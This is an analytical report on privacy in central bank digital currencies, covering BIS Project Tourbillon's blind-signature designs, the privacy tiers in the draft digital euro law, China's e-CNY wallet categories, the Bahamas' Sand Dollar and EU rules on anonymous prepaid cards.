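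But listing coins at withdrawal brings back the problem that blind signatures solved. If Alice's phone sent the hash 9 along with the blinded number 17, the central bank would recognise her coin later. Her phone therefore sends the hash separately through a mix network, a chain of computers that shuffles messages from many people until nobody can tell who sent which.

The phone wraps the hash in several layers of encryption, one for each computer in the chain. The first computer collects a batch of these messages, strips the outer layer off each, shuffles them and passes them on. Each later computer does the same, and the bare hashes reach the central bank in random order. BIS used teams of five computers, picked at random for each batch. If one of the five keeps its shuffle secret, the other four together cannot reconstruct the original order.

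eCash 2.0 protects Alice less than the blinding in eCash 1.0 does. A coin in eCash 1.0 could have come from anyone who had withdrawn one of that value, but in eCash 2.0 it could only have come from someone in the same batch. If three people contributed to a batch, Alice's anonymity set is three. An attacker who could compare withdrawals and payments over many batches might use statistics to narrow it further. The BIS thinks a newer mix network, which Chaum helped design, could remove this weakness.

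The network also needs at least one honest operator. BIS expects the commercial banks and the central bank to run the computers, but these institutions might want to link payments to customers. It would be easier to believe that at least one operator is honest if an outside body, such as a consumer organisation, ran some of the computers.

An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could forge eCash 1.0 coins but could not undo the blinding. In eCash 2.0, the attacker could not pass off forged coins but could decrypt the mix network's messages, including any recorded years earlier, and so reduce the anonymity set to one.

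Auerbach (2025), in *Balancing Privacy and Public Policy Objectives*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Bern, doubts that the unspent list adds much protection against counterfeiting. A counterfeiter with the stolen keys could bribe a commercial bank to send the hashes of fake coins into the mix network without debiting anyone's account. But this attack requires a corrupt bank as well as stolen keys, and the central bank could detect it by comparing the value of the coins on its list with the value it had issued and not yet redeemed. In the original design, which Chaum and Moser (2022) describe in *eCash 2.0*, only the central bank can admit a hash to the mix, which would make the attack even harder.

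### How fast the prototypes ran

At first the prototypes could process about 250 transactions a second, and under load the central bank's servers took around 40 seconds to respond. The team rewrote the code to handle more operations in parallel, gave the machines more processors and memory, and added duplicate central bank servers. The average response time fell to about five milliseconds, and a payment took about a second from start to finish.

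| Maximum transactions a second | eCash 1.0 | eCash 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, before the improvements | About 250 | About 250 |
| RSA, after the improvements | 2,452 | 2,269 |
| Quantum-safe signatures | 11 | 20 |
| Slowdown from quantum-safe signatures | 223 times | 113 times |

At a constant 2,452 transactions a second, the system would process about 210 million a day. That is more than 20 for each person in Switzerland but fewer than one for each person in the euro area, and real payments peak at lunchtime and before holidays. A large currency area would need more servers. Adding them should work, because the central bank can check each coin independently, but the team demonstrated only the first tenfold increase. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle with RSA, since Chaum and colleagues estimated that GNU Taler, a related payment system, would cost less than $0.0001 per transaction at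 scale.

The team then replaced RSA with a blind signature that quantum computers should not be able to forge. It relies on lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions. Alice's phone locks the coin's details in a cryptographic commitment and sends it to the central bank with a zero-knowledge proof that the commitment has the right form. The central bank then signs the commitment. To spend the coin, the phone gives a second proof that it has a valid signature, without showing the signature.

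These proofs take far more computing than a few multiplications. Payment time rose from just over one second to more than five, and throughput fell sharply. At 11 transactions a second, a system could handle about 950,000 payments a day, or one per Swiss resident every nine or ten days. BIS says throughput fell by a factor of more than 200, which is right for eCash 1.0, but the factor for eCash 2.0 was about 113. BIS does not explain why eCash 2.0, the more complicated system, ran faster in this test.

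The quantum-safe figures are a rough guide at best. This version could handle only one coin at a time and could not exchange a large coin for smaller ones. Withdrawing coins in parallel would make a four-coin withdrawal about four times as fast. But the mix network still used ordinary encryption, so the test left out some of the extra computation needed to make eCash 2.0 fully quantum-safe.

### How authorities would catch illicit payments

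Tourbillon relies on three institutions to deal with crime. A commercial bank checks the identity of every consumer and merchant before they can use the system. The payee's bank sees all the payee's income and runs anti-money-laundering checks on it, while the central bank monitors the totals.

The second of these checks matters most. A drug dealer who accepted toubies would have to redeem them through a bank that knew the dealer's name, and a restaurant could not hide its takings from the tax office as easily as it can with cash. In the design by Chaum and colleagues, the customer also uses the coin to sign the contract of sale, so investigators who noticed unusual income could ask to see what the merchant had sold.

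A payer can also choose to expose the payee. Alice's phone keeps the secret number of each coin she spends, which lets her prove where a coin went. The victim of a ransom demand could give the number to the police, who could then find the account that received the money. Chaum and Moser argue that this makes the currency unsuitable for extortion and bribery. Tourbillon deals with large ransoms by making the recipient traceable, whereas the ECB's vouchers capped anonymous spending.

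Goodell, Al Nakib and Aste (2025) defend this general approach in *Retail Central Bank Digital Currency*. They criticise a 2022 US Federal Reserve paper for assuming that fighting crime requires limits on everyone's privacy. They argue that a system could protect payers' privacy completely while making payees fully transparent, and that it could identify people when they withdraw money without identifying them again when they spend it.

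The approach works less well when the payer is the suspect. If someone bought the parts for a weapon from several ordinary shops, the shops' income would look normal. The buyer's bank could tell the police how much the buyer had withdrawn, but not where the money had gone.

As with the vouchers, a criminal could gather large anonymous sums by paying many people for the use of their accounts, or by stealing coins with malware on people's phones. Chaum and colleagues offer a daily withdrawal limit as an option, which would slow this down, but large payments would still be anonymous.

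Chaum and Moser propose a stronger defence. Users would memorise a passphrase that controls their coins and prove at a bank branch, with their phone out of view, that they know it. They could then always spend the coins themselves or trace where they went, so a criminal could never be sure of keeping coins that came from someone else's account. In BIS's description of the prototypes, consumers only pass an identity check and install the app, so the project provides no evidence on whether this defence would work.

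The Tourbillon team built a dashboard that showed the amount of currency in circulation and the rates of withdrawal and redemption in real time. These figures would help the central bank manage the money supply and notice large-scale counterfeiting, but would not identify individual launderers.

The central bank also receives more than totals. According to BIS's *Project Tourbillon* web page, it can see the amount of each transaction, though not who is involved. It needs to see the amounts because it checks every coin. The dashboard adds up data the central bank already receives, and a central bank that wanted to keep a record of each payment's amount, time and receiving bank could do so. Goodell and colleagues point out that people cannot verify how an institution uses data once it has collected them. On that view, blind signatures protect privacy better than a promise to look only at totals.

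### Who could still identify the payer

One of the project's security conditions is that nobody can link Alice's payments to her withdrawals, even if several participants work together. The annex of the BIS report that sets out this condition also describes how participants might link the two.

Alice's bank knows when she withdrew coins and in which values, and the central bank knows when shops redeemed coins of those values. If the two combined their records, they might be able to work out that Alice had spent her money, and when. For example, if she withdrew an unusual combination of coins at 8:55 and a shop redeemed the same combination at 9:00, the banks could make a good guess that the coins were hers, even though the serial numbers would reveal nothing. The BIS report discusses this risk under eCash 2.0, but the banks see the same values and times in eCash 1.0. The "unconditional" anonymity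 that the report attributes to eCash 1.0 therefore covers the coins' serial numbers but not the value or timing of the payment.

*A Scalable Architecture for Electronic Payments* (2021), which describes a similar system, advises users to leave some time between withdrawing a coin and spending it, so that the payment is harder to match to the withdrawal. This only helps if other people withdraw similar coins in the meantime, and few people who need money at the till will want to wait.

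A commercial bank could also work with a supermarket to list the bank's customers who live nearby and have withdrawn at least the amount of a given payment. The list might contain thousands of names for a sandwich but only one or two for a very large bill. Tourbillon's rules are the same for all amounts, but in practice a larger payment has a smaller anonymity set.

Coin values further weaken anonymity. The highest denomination was 8, so a 40,000-toubie car would take about 5,000 coins. A real system would need larger denominations, but few people would withdraw them, and the central bank sees each coin's value both when it signs the coin and when it redeems it. The handful of cloud customers who spend millions on computing would face the same problem.

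Some threats come from outside the payment system. A loyalty card or a camera with facial recognition can link a shopper to a payment, and researchers have re-identified people from card records that contained no names. Alice's phone also sends her coins to the shop's bank over the internet. Unless something hides the phone's IP address, that bank could learn roughly where she is and perhaps recognise her next time, a risk the report does not discuss.

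### Legal questions and missing payment types

Project Tourbillon showed that engineers can build payer anonymity into a CBDC, but it did not assess whether a bank could lawfully offer it. The Financial Action Task Force's "travel rule" requires payment companies to collect information about the payer and pass it along the payment chain. BIS says in a footnote that the rule might apply to a CBDC and could then create barriers to payer anonymity.

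The task force's standards already limit identity checks on one-off customers to larger transactions. If lawmakers limited the travel rule to larger toubie payments in a similar way, Tourbillon would have the tier based on payment amount that its designers left out.

The prototypes also covered only payments from consumers to merchants. BIS considers payments between individuals straightforward in principle but left them out for simplicity. Because the design hides only payers, it would protect people less well in these payments, where they are as likely to receive money as to spend it. If Alice repaid Bob for lunch, Bob would have to redeem the coins through his bank, which would see the money arrive, whereas no bank would know if she repaid him with a banknote.

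Anonymity can make payment disputes hard to resolve, even at a shop. In eCash 1.0, a dishonest merchant could accept a customer's coins and claim that the payment had failed. The customer would find it hard to prove otherwise, because no record connects her to the coins. BIS mainly tested payments that went smoothly and left exceptional cases, offline payments and a workable business model for later.

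### Work since 2023

BIS lists Tourbillon as concluded, and no direct successor seems to have followed. The closest later work is a project with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which BIS's *Project Aurum 2.0* web page still listed as ongoing in October 2026. BIS's *Project Aurum Phase 2* describes a different design, in which banks verify a unique pseudonym for each user and zero-knowledge proofs hide transaction details. A bank that has verified a pseudonym can presumably connect it to a name, so payers would rely more on their bank's discretion than they did in Tourbillon.

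Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) address the quantum problem in *Qurrency*, proposing a platform for digital assets that is meant to be private, open to audit and secure against quantum computers. Nijsse and Pinto still describe blind signatures as promising for CBDCs. The Swiss National Bank, the central bank that knows Tourbillon best, may never use it. Ledger Insights thought the bank unlikely to issue a digital currency for the public any time soon.

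## The digital euro's offline and online privacy rules

The Tourbillon team could leave open whether a bank may lawfully offer anonymous payments, but the lawmakers writing the rules for the digital euro have to decide. Under the current drafts, payments between two devices held close together would be about as private as cash, while internet payments of any size would be about as private as bank transfers.

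The European Commission proposed the law in June 2023. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, must now agree on a final version. Freshfields' *Europe’s digital euro heads to last stage of negotiations* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its negotiating position on 19 December 2025 and Parliament adopted its own on 9 July 2026. The two texts are good evidence of which privacy tiers politicians will accept, but no evidence of how well the tiers would work, because the public has not yet made any payments in digital euros.

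### How the two channels work

An offline payment needs two local storage devices, tamper-resistant chips that might sit in a phone or a payment card. Suppose Alice wants to pay Bob €20 this way.

1. Alice's payment provider, a bank or payment company that has already checked her identity, registers her device under her name.
2. Alice loads €100 onto the device from her digital euro account. Her provider records the amount, the date and hour, the account number and the device's identifier. It must hand these over if the authorities that investigate money laundering ask for them.
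3. She holds her device near Bob's. The two devices approve and settle the payment themselves, without contacting a provider or the central banks' ledger.
4. Bob can keep the €20 on his device, spend it offline or move it into his account. If he moves it, his provider records the deposit but not who paid him.

The Council of the EU's *Single currency Package* (2025) and the European Parliament's position (2026) both compare this with taking banknotes from a cash machine. The provider knows how much Alice took out but not where she spent it. Both texts forbid providers and central banks from retaining data on offline payments. Under Parliament's text, the device would keep a record only if its owner asked for one.

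This channel relies heavily on the hardware. In Tourbillon, the central bank's lists stopped people from spending a coin twice, but two offline devices cannot check a list. If Alice broke into her chip and copied her €100, Bob's device might accept the copy. Both texts therefore let the central banks process device numbers when they look for counterfeits. The Council would also let providers process data on offline payments where the security of the offline euro strictly requires it. That exception could stay very small or grow, depending on how often criminals break the chips.

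An online payment goes through accounts. Alice's provider knows her name, the amount and the account she is paying. The central banks settle the payment on their own system, where they see the amount and pseudonyms for the two accounts. Only a user's provider can match that user's pseudonym to a name. Anti-money-laundering law applies in full, including the EU's version of the travel rule, which Tourbillon's designers feared might be a barrier to payer anonymity.

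The Council would forbid the central banks to ask providers for identifying information, or to identify users using information from their other work, such as supervising banks. Parliament would require a settlement system in which the central banks cannot identify any individual user. Under either version, a history of payments could build up under each pseudonym and reveal the user's identity. Parliament's version sounds stricter, but the central banks would find it hard to meet if they kept these histories for long.

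The table shows who would learn what. The two texts differ only in detail here.

| Party | Enrolment | Loading an offline device | Offline payment | Online payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer's provider | Payer's name and device identifier | Amount, time, device and account numbers | Nothing | Payer's name, amount, payee's account |
| Payee's provider | Payee's name and device identifier | Nothing about the payer | Nothing, unless the payee deposits the money | Payee's name, amount, payer's account |
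| Central banks | Pseudonymous identifier, account number, holding limit | Pseudonymised account data | Nothing | Amount and pseudonyms |
| Fraud-detection service | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Account identifiers, amount, range of internet addresses |

The fraud-detection service would look for patterns that no single provider could see, such as one swindler collecting money from customers of ten banks. The Council would allow the ECB to set up the service, and Parliament would require it to do so. Neither would let the service cover offline payments.

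### What caps the offline tier

The need for physical proximity does much to limit offline payments. Someone who wants to move €10,000 offline has to meet the recipient, or send a person or device to do so, much as they would with banknotes.

The Commission could also set limits in euros on each payment and on the amount a device may hold. Neither text gives a figure. The Council wants the limits to be high enough for people to buy necessities for at least 72 hours, because the offline euro is also meant to work when networks fail. A government could ask for a lower payment limit for its own residents if it showed that money laundering made one necessary. In a severe disruption, the Commission could raise the limits for up to three months at a time.

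Parliament gives the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) a larger role. AMLA would recommend both limits within six months of the law entering into force. The Commission would have to take the recommendation into account, along with the aim of offering privacy similar to that of banknotes.

A limit on each payment would do little by itself, since Alice and Bob could touch their devices together again. The limit on holdings matters more, but it does not cap spending over time. If a device could hold €500, and Alice emptied and reloaded it every day, she could spend €15,000 offline in a 30-day month. Her provider would see 30 withdrawals of €500 and might well find them suspicious, but it would not know who received the money. The ECB's 2019 vouchers, by contrast, capped the monthly total. Parliament's text mentions "accumulated" transaction limits, which might allow a similar cap.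 The device would then have to keep a running total, but would not have to show it to anyone.

Because of these limits, a payment's privacy also depends partly on its amount. A buyer whose device could hold only €500 would have to pay for a €2,000 sofa online, through a provider that knew their name. But a €3 e-book bought on a website would leave the same kind of record.

### One holding limit, several providers

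The digital euro would also limit how much each person can hold, counting online and offline money together. The limit is meant to protect financial stability, because banks could run short of funds if customers moved large deposits into central bank money during a panic. Like the vouchers' cap, it depends on recognising the same person at every provider.

Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is €3,000. Alice sets aside €500 of it for her offline device, which leaves €2,500 for online accounts. She allots €1,500 to an account at her bank and later asks a payment company for a second account.

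The payment company checks Alice's identity and looks up her identifier in a central register. The register shows that she already has an account and how much of her limit she has allotted to it. The company can then open an account with a limit of up to €1,000. Because Alice divides her limit in advance, the two providers do not need to compare balances every time she pays, and neither needs to see her payments at the other.

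The drafts call this register the "single access point". The ECB could run it alone or with the national central banks. It would process each user's identifier, proof of their claim to the money, account number, balance, chosen limit and type of account. If Alice's bank failed or lost its data, another provider could also use the register to restore her access to her money, because the register would include her balance.

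The register would contain no names, and both texts require safeguards to prevent anyone except a user's current or prospective provider from working out who the user is. But the definitions don't specify how two providers would arrive at the same identifier for the same person. If they ran Alice's national identity number through a public formula, for example, anyone with a list of identity numbers could run them all through the same formula and find her entry. A secret key would prevent this, but someone would have to hold it. A regulator adding up one customer's training runs across several cloud providers would face the same difficulty.

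### Objections to the register

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) issued a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal in October 2023. The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS monitors the EU's own institutions. According to the EDPB's *Digital euro*, the two bodies asked for clarification of how the register would use people's identifiers. They also recommended assessing whether the register was necessary and proportionate (EDPS, 2023).

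The EDPB and EDPS suggested technical measures that would store the data in several places instead of one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB and EDPS joint opinion on the proposal for a regulation*. For instance, each provider might keep its own customers' entries and disclose only how much of a person's limit was left. A thief who broke into one provider would get only part of the data. This would reduce the harm from a breach, but the providers would still need a common identifier to recognise people.

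The objection has had limited effect. Both texts keep the register and provide for the central banks to consider decentralised storage "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the institutions that would run the register. Parliament adds a duty to process no more personal data than the register strictly needs.

The European Parliament's civil liberties committee raised a different problem in an opinion printed with Parliament's report. The online and offline limits share one total, so Alice has to tell her provider how much of that total she wants to use offline. The committee argued that this reveals how much offline money she holds or wants to hold, whereas nobody has to declare how much cash they keep at home. It proposed two independent limits.

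The leak is small, because Alice's chosen ceiling of €500 shows only the most she could be holding offline, and she might have €20 on the device. If she chose the highest offline ceiling on her first day and never changed it, the setting would reveal very little, but she would have less room online. Independent limits would avoid this trade-off, though the ECB would probably lower each of them to keep the same total. The main text does not include the committee's proposal, and both institutions still subtract the offline limit from the overall one.

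### The idea of a threshold for small online payments

The register concerns how much people hold. The longest-running argument about how they pay is whether small online payments should escape tracing.

The ECB considered this for a while after it dropped the vouchers, but its baseline design let intermediaries see every payment.

In October 2022 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) took up the idea and called for a "privacy threshold" for both online and offline payments (CMS Law-Now, *European data board recommends reforming legal framework for introduction of digital euro*, 2022). Intermediaries would neither check payments below a certain value nor record them in their accounts. The board argued that everyday payments carry little risk of money laundering and that people would not trust the new currency without such a threshold.

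The Commission's June 2023 proposal gave special treatment only to offline payments. In their joint opinion that October, the EDPB and the EDPS "strongly recommended" adding a threshold for online payments, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU data watchdog urges more privacy safeguards for digital euro* (2023). The article also mentions consumers' fears that the authorities could track their spending.

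Neither the Council nor Parliament has adopted the recommendation. The Council's text puts every online payment under the full anti-money-laundering rules and includes no plan to study exemptions. Parliament's text does the same for now, but requires the Commission to report, within three years of the first issuance, on a special regime for low-value online payments with "similar privacy features" to offline ones. The Commission would have to propose legislation only "where appropriate".

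Under both texts, AMLA is to identify simplified identity checks for low-risk transactions and customers. A person might then open an account with fewer documents, somewhat like the tiered wallets in use elsewhere. The provider would still see each payment.

### Would a threshold be a good idea?

The main reason to have a privacy rule for online payments is that the offline euro cannot be used on the internet. Someone who wants to buy a pregnancy test or a book about divorce, or donate to a political party, can pay in cash at a shop or a collection tin, and could use the offline euro there too, but can use neither on a website. As more shopping moves online, a privacy rule that covers only face-to-face payments will cover a shrinking share of what people buy.

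Supporters can also point to the ECB's public consultation, which ran from October 2020 to January 2021 and drew more than 8,200 responses. When asked to rank the features they wanted in a digital euro, 43% of respondents put privacy first, with security second at 18%.

But the respondents chose to take part. Most were men, and nearly half lived in Germany, where people are especially attached to cash. The figure shows that privacy mattered a great deal to people who cared enough about a digital euro to fill in a long questionnaire, not that 43% of Europeans rank it first. Ranking privacy first also doesn't mean wanting anonymity, which fewer than one in ten of the members of the public who responded supported in full. A later study for the ECB, cited in both legislative texts, covered people with little or no access to banking or the internet. They cared most about a payment method that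 was easy, secure and free. The survey evidence is therefore a reason to take privacy seriously, but it provides little support for this particular threshold.

The Council of the EU argues that online central bank money would be as liquid as cash but without cash's "limitations on portability", and could therefore carry a greater risk of money laundering. If the law exempted online payments below €50, a launderer's software could split €10,000 into small payments and send them within minutes to accounts in several countries. Moving the same sum offline would require meeting people in person.

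Providers could stop this kind of structuring by adding up each customer's small payments, but they would then be keeping the records that the threshold was supposed to prevent. This objection is serious for a per-payment threshold but much weaker for a monthly allowance per person, like the 2019 vouchers. Launderers could still get around an allowance by paying people for the use of their accounts.

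Fraud is a separate problem. The Council notes that instant payments have higher fraud rates than conventional transfers, and a bank that kept no record of a payment could not help a customer who had been tricked into making it. Letting the payer keep the proof, as in Tourbillon, would help individual victims. But if a swindler took €30 from each of a thousand people, the fraud-detection service would still not detect the fraud until enough of them complained.

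How much privacy a threshold provides also depends largely on what it exempts small payments from. The board proposed in 2022 that intermediaries should not record these payments at all. Under a weaker version, intermediaries would record them but not screen them for money laundering. This would spare customers some false alarms and intrusive questions, but their bank could still see sensitive purchases such as the pregnancy test.

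The stronger version does not fit the planned online system, because a provider that manages Alice's account will see her balance fall by €12. In 2022 the EDPB recommended a peer-to-peer design, in which users pay each other more directly, over one built on accounts. Parliament's text defines the online euro as "account-based". A threshold that hid small payments from providers would therefore need different technology as well as a different rule, and could be expensive to add after launch.

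Parliament also wants the Commission to study whether offline devices could pay each other at a distance over a secure connection, which might achieve the same result. If they could, Alice might buy an e-book with money from her chip, and her provider would see only that she had loaded the chip. But offline payments now require the two devices to be close together, which helps prevent laundering. Without that requirement, prevention would depend entirely on the limits on amounts. The Commission and AMLA would have to answer much the same objections as for a threshold.

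Lawmakers had good reasons to reject an exemption for every payment under €50. The case against a capped allowance is weaker, but neither text includes one. Waiting for real payment data is defensible, but that data will come from a system that cannot easily offer the stronger kind of privacy.

### What survived the bargaining

The offline tier has had broad support throughout, even when the rest of the project did not. *Digital euro*, the European Parliament's summary of the law's progress, reports that the first member in charge of the file, Stefan Berger, presented a draft in February 2024 that never came to a vote. His successor, Fernando Navarrete Rojas, proposed in late 2025 to establish the offline euro immediately, and the online euro only if the Commission found that no suitable private European payment system existed.

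Navarrete had long been sceptical of the project and still favoured private payment systems at the start of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs set to take position on digital euro regulatory framework*. The eventual compromise kept both channels and dropped the condition. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back digital euro plan with strict privacy and cash safeguards* reports that Parliament's economic committee approved it by 43 votes to 14, with one abstention. The full Parliament then voted to open negotiations by 416 to 169, with 22 abstentions, according to the campaign group Positive Money Europe's *EU Parliament sends digital euro into final negotiations* (2026).

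The offline tier probably succeeded partly because it resembles cash, which the law already permits. Lawmakers who accept that people may withdraw banknotes and spend them unobserved can accept a chip that does much the same. Private online payments have no such familiar counterpart, so their supporters have to argue for a new exception.

The remaining disagreements about privacy are fairly narrow. Freshfields ranks privacy just below the leading issues, which are who sets the ceiling for the holding limit and how much providers may charge merchants. Negotiators still have to settle exactly what data the providers and central banks may process and which technical safeguards they must use. They are unlikely to add a threshold for small online payments, since neither side's text contains one. Supporters of a threshold can realistically expect, at most, that the final text will keep Parliament's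 study.

### The timetable

Negotiations were due to begin on 13 July 2026, and the institutions hoped to agree before the end of the year. The law was still a draft at the beginning of December.

The ECB is meanwhile preparing a pilot. Its *Digital euro progress report* (2026), published on 2 December, covers work from November 2025 to October 2026. According to the Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026), the pilot should start in the second half of 2027 with 36 payment providers and a range of merchants. The users will be staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks. They will pay with a "beta digital euro" that is close to the version in the draft law but is not legal tender.

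The pilot should show whether the devices and accounts work in ordinary shops. It will be less informative about privacy because the participants are central bank employees who know their employer is running the test, so they are unlikely to launder money or buy anything they would rather hide.

The ECB aims to be ready to issue the digital euro as early as 2029 if the law passes in time. Both texts would require it to announce the date at least two years ahead, so to issue in 2029 it would have to announce by the end of 2027. The pilot will have run for at most six months by then. On that timetable, Parliament's study of small online payments could arrive as late as 2032.

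## Tiered wallets and prepaid cards already in use

Ordinary people in China and the Bahamas have had digital currencies with privacy tiers for years, and anonymous prepaid cards have been on sale in the EU for even longer. The digital euro's first users will be central bank staff, so these older systems provide the only evidence of how tiers work with real users, including criminals, and with authorities that want to trace them. The evidence is patchy because operators mostly publish totals rather than figures for each tier.

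### The digital yuan's four wallets

The People's Bank of China began trials of the digital yuan, or e-CNY, in 2019. Banks and payment companies run the wallets, which come in four categories.

| Category | What the user needs | Balance limit (yuan) | Limit per payment | Limit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A mobile phone number | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 | Phone number and identity document | 20,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
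| 2 | The same, plus a Chinese bank account | 500,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | An identity check in person at a bank | None | None | None |

Chinese media reported the limits for Categories 1 to 3 in 2021, and those limits may have changed since. The Category 4 figures come from *e-CNY*, a Hong Kong Monetary Authority web page revised in July 2026. They apply to wallets opened with Hong Kong phone numbers but match the mainland limits that Forkast reported earlier.

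A Category 4 wallet can hold roughly $1,400, at about seven yuan to the dollar. Its yearly spending limit is 50,000 yuan, which someone spending the daily maximum would reach in ten days.

DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) translates the project's slogan as "small amounts are anonymous, big amounts are traceable". The slogan is misleading, because even small payments from a Category 2 wallet are not anonymous. Alice would need a separate Category 4 wallet to make small payments that aren't linked to her name.

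The HKMA says a phone number can open one wallet with each of the five participating operators, so Alice could have five wallets in Hong Kong. If the limits apply to each wallet separately, she could hold 50,000 yuan and spend 25,000 a day without showing any document. The operators could add up her balances and spending by comparing phone numbers, but the HKMA doesn't say whether they do. The digital euro's central register is meant to stop people from using several wallets to exceed limits.

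### Who can identify the owner of a phone-number wallet

Mu Changchun, then head of the central bank's digital currency research institute, said in 2021 that wallets opened with a phone number were "completely anonymous" to the central bank and the operators. But as DigiChina points out, China has required identification to get a phone number since 2010, so the phone company knows the owner's name. Mu's claim relies on data protection laws that forbid phone companies from passing on the name.

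Police can still find out who owns a wallet. Mu gave the example of a wallet whose payments suggested telephone fraud. The central bank could refer it to the police, who could then ask the phone company or a bank for the owner's name. The central bank itself would need a warrant to get the name, according to Ledger Insights' *Digital yuan’s anonymity is misunderstood, says China’s digital currency leader*.

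The operator therefore sees the payments and a phone number, while the phone company has the name but not the payments. Mu said the system also hides the payer's information from the shop. The phone number thus serves as a pseudonym for the user of a Category 4 wallet.

A phone number is a weak pseudonym because people give it to employers, delivery companies and friends. Any of them could tell the operator whose wallet it is. In Hong Kong, users also top up their wallets from ordinary bank accounts, so their bank knows that a named customer has bought digital yuan.

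Researchers at University College London also questioned the claim of anonymity. They argued that users should have full control of their wallets, according to Central Banking's *Digital yuan project should rethink anonymity, paper urges*.

### What changed in 2026

On 1 January 2026, China changed the digital yuan from a substitute for cash into something closer to a bank deposit. The State Council of China reports that digital yuan held in commercial bank wallets is now a liability of the bank, so strictly speaking it is no longer central bank digital currency.

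Banks must now pay interest on digital yuan balances, but only in real-name wallets, according to Yicai's *China's Banks to Start Paying Interest on Digital Yuan From 2026*. Ke (2026), in the law article *法偿性存款* ("Legal-tender deposits"), explains that anonymous wallets earn no interest because of financial regulation and tax administration.

Few people will give up their privacy to earn interest on a wallet. China's largest banks paid about 0.05% a year on current accounts in 2025. At that rate, a full Category 4 wallet would earn five yuan a year, less than a dollar.

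Ke argues that deposit insurance should cover anonymous wallets too, but notes that the insurance fund has in practice required a depositor's real details before paying out. If a bank failed, the owner of an anonymous wallet might have to identify themselves to get their money back.

Convenience is another reason to show identification. Wu (2026), in *从未体验过的便利* ("Convenience never experienced before"), describes a card that foreign visitors can get at Beijing's airports by showing a passport. It combines digital yuan payments, mobile phone service and public transport, and visitors don't have to install a payment app, so a tired traveller will probably not look for a more private option. Bank of China has issued more than 10,000 of the cards.

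China's central bank had not published its plan for the new system by mid-January, according to Trivium China's *PBoC reclassifies e-CNY as interest-bearing deposit in major overhaul* (2026). The HKMA's July figures suggest the Category 4 limits did not change.

### How many people use the lowest tier

China does not seem to publish the number of wallets in each category. By the end of November 2025, people had opened about 230 million personal wallets and companies almost 19 million, according to Xin, in *China to launch next-generation digital yuan framework in 2026*. Together these wallets had handled 3.48 billion transactions worth 16.7 trillion yuan.

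The totals give a rough upper bound on the share of money that moved through Category 4 wallets. The average transaction was about 4,800 yuan, more than twice what a Category 4 wallet can pay at once. Even if all 3.48 billion transactions had come from Category 4 wallets, at the full 2,000 yuan each, they would have added up to only 7 trillion yuan. At least 58% of the money must therefore have moved through other wallets, including those of companies. The totals don't show how many people use Category 4 wallets, since millions could be making small payments.

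Many wallets are probably rarely used. The totals average about 14 transactions per wallet over six years, and Nijsse and Pinto report that most people prefer the payment apps Alipay and WeChat Pay.

The Hong Kong pilot offers only Category 4 wallets. People had opened about 80,000 wallets with Hong Kong numbers by March 2026, according to Caixin's *Hong Kong, Mainland Regulators Weigh Digital Yuan Wallet Upgrades* (2026). This figure doesn't show how many would choose the lowest tier if they had a choice, and it is unclear how many of the wallets are in use. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ21*, a written answer to a legislator in October 2025, states that the HKMA keeps no statistics on the number of wallets or how often people use them.

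Data on misuse are just as scarce. Chinese police have reported cases of fraudsters laundering money through digital yuan wallets, but there seem to be no public figures on how common this is or which categories of wallet the fraudsters used.

### The Sand Dollar's basic and verified wallets

The Bahamas launched the Sand Dollar nationwide in October 2020. One aim was to reach people on remote islands, for whom a trip to the bank can take a whole day. A strict identity check would have kept some of them out, so the central bank created a basic wallet that requires no official identity document.

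Wenker (2022), in *Retail Central Bank Digital Currencies, Disintermediation and Financial Privacy*, gives the limits in Bahamian dollars, which are worth the same as US dollars:

| Wallet | Official ID | Balance limit | Monthly transaction limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier I (basic) | Not required | $500 | $1,500 |
| Tier II (verified) | Required | $8,000 | $10,000 |

Nijsse and Pinto give the same amounts for the basic wallet in 2026, so its limits seem not to have changed. They describe the $500 as a limit on each transaction, not on the balance, but this makes little practical difference because nobody can spend more than the wallet holds.

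The basic wallet requires no identity check, but it gives users less privacy than that might suggest. Nijsse and Pinto found no privacy technology that hides what users do or who they are. The system records each wallet's payments, and on an island with a few hundred residents and two shops, a week of payments might be enough to identify the owner.

Nigeria's eNaira also has lighter identity checks for its basic wallets, but Nijsse and Pinto report that it is tied to individual bank accounts, so it lacks the privacy of cash and does little for people without an account.

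Uptake in the Bahamas has been low. In early 2022 there were about 28,000 wallets, enough for 7% of the population, but only about $303,000 in circulation, or $11 per wallet. Nijsse and Pinto put the later total at $2.5 million, or about $6 per resident. Neither source gives figures on misuse or on how many people stayed in Tier I.

Nijsse and Pinto suggest that the Chinese, Nigerian and Bahamian currencies struggled to find users partly because they launched without strong privacy. They also give other good reasons. Chinese shoppers already had two popular payment apps, and few Bahamian shops accepted the Sand Dollar. Without a comparable currency that offered strong privacy, it is hard to tell how much privacy mattered.

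### Europe's anonymous prepaid cards

The EU has the longest record of changing the limits on an anonymous tier. Since 2005, its anti-money-laundering laws have let card issuers skip the identity check on prepaid cards that hold small amounts. Someone can buy such a card with cash and use it without giving a name.

| EU law | Card that cannot be topped up | Card that can be topped up |
|---|---|---|
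| 2005 directive | €150 | €2,500 a year |
| 2009 directive | €250 | €2,500 a year |
| 2015 directive | €250 | €250 a month, in one country only |
| 2018 directive | €150 | €150 a month, in one country only |
| Regulation applying from July 2027 | €150, with limits on its use | No exemption |

Lawmakers raised the first limit in 2009 as part of a law meant to encourage electronic money. They also let countries allow up to €500 on cards that worked only within their borders.

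French officials said the terrorists who attacked Paris in November 2015 had used prepaid cards in their preparations, and the European Commission proposed lower limits in July 2016. The resulting 2018 directive cut the standard limit to €150, removed the €500 option and excluded online payments above €50 from the exemption. It also allowed countries to refuse all payments from anonymous cards.

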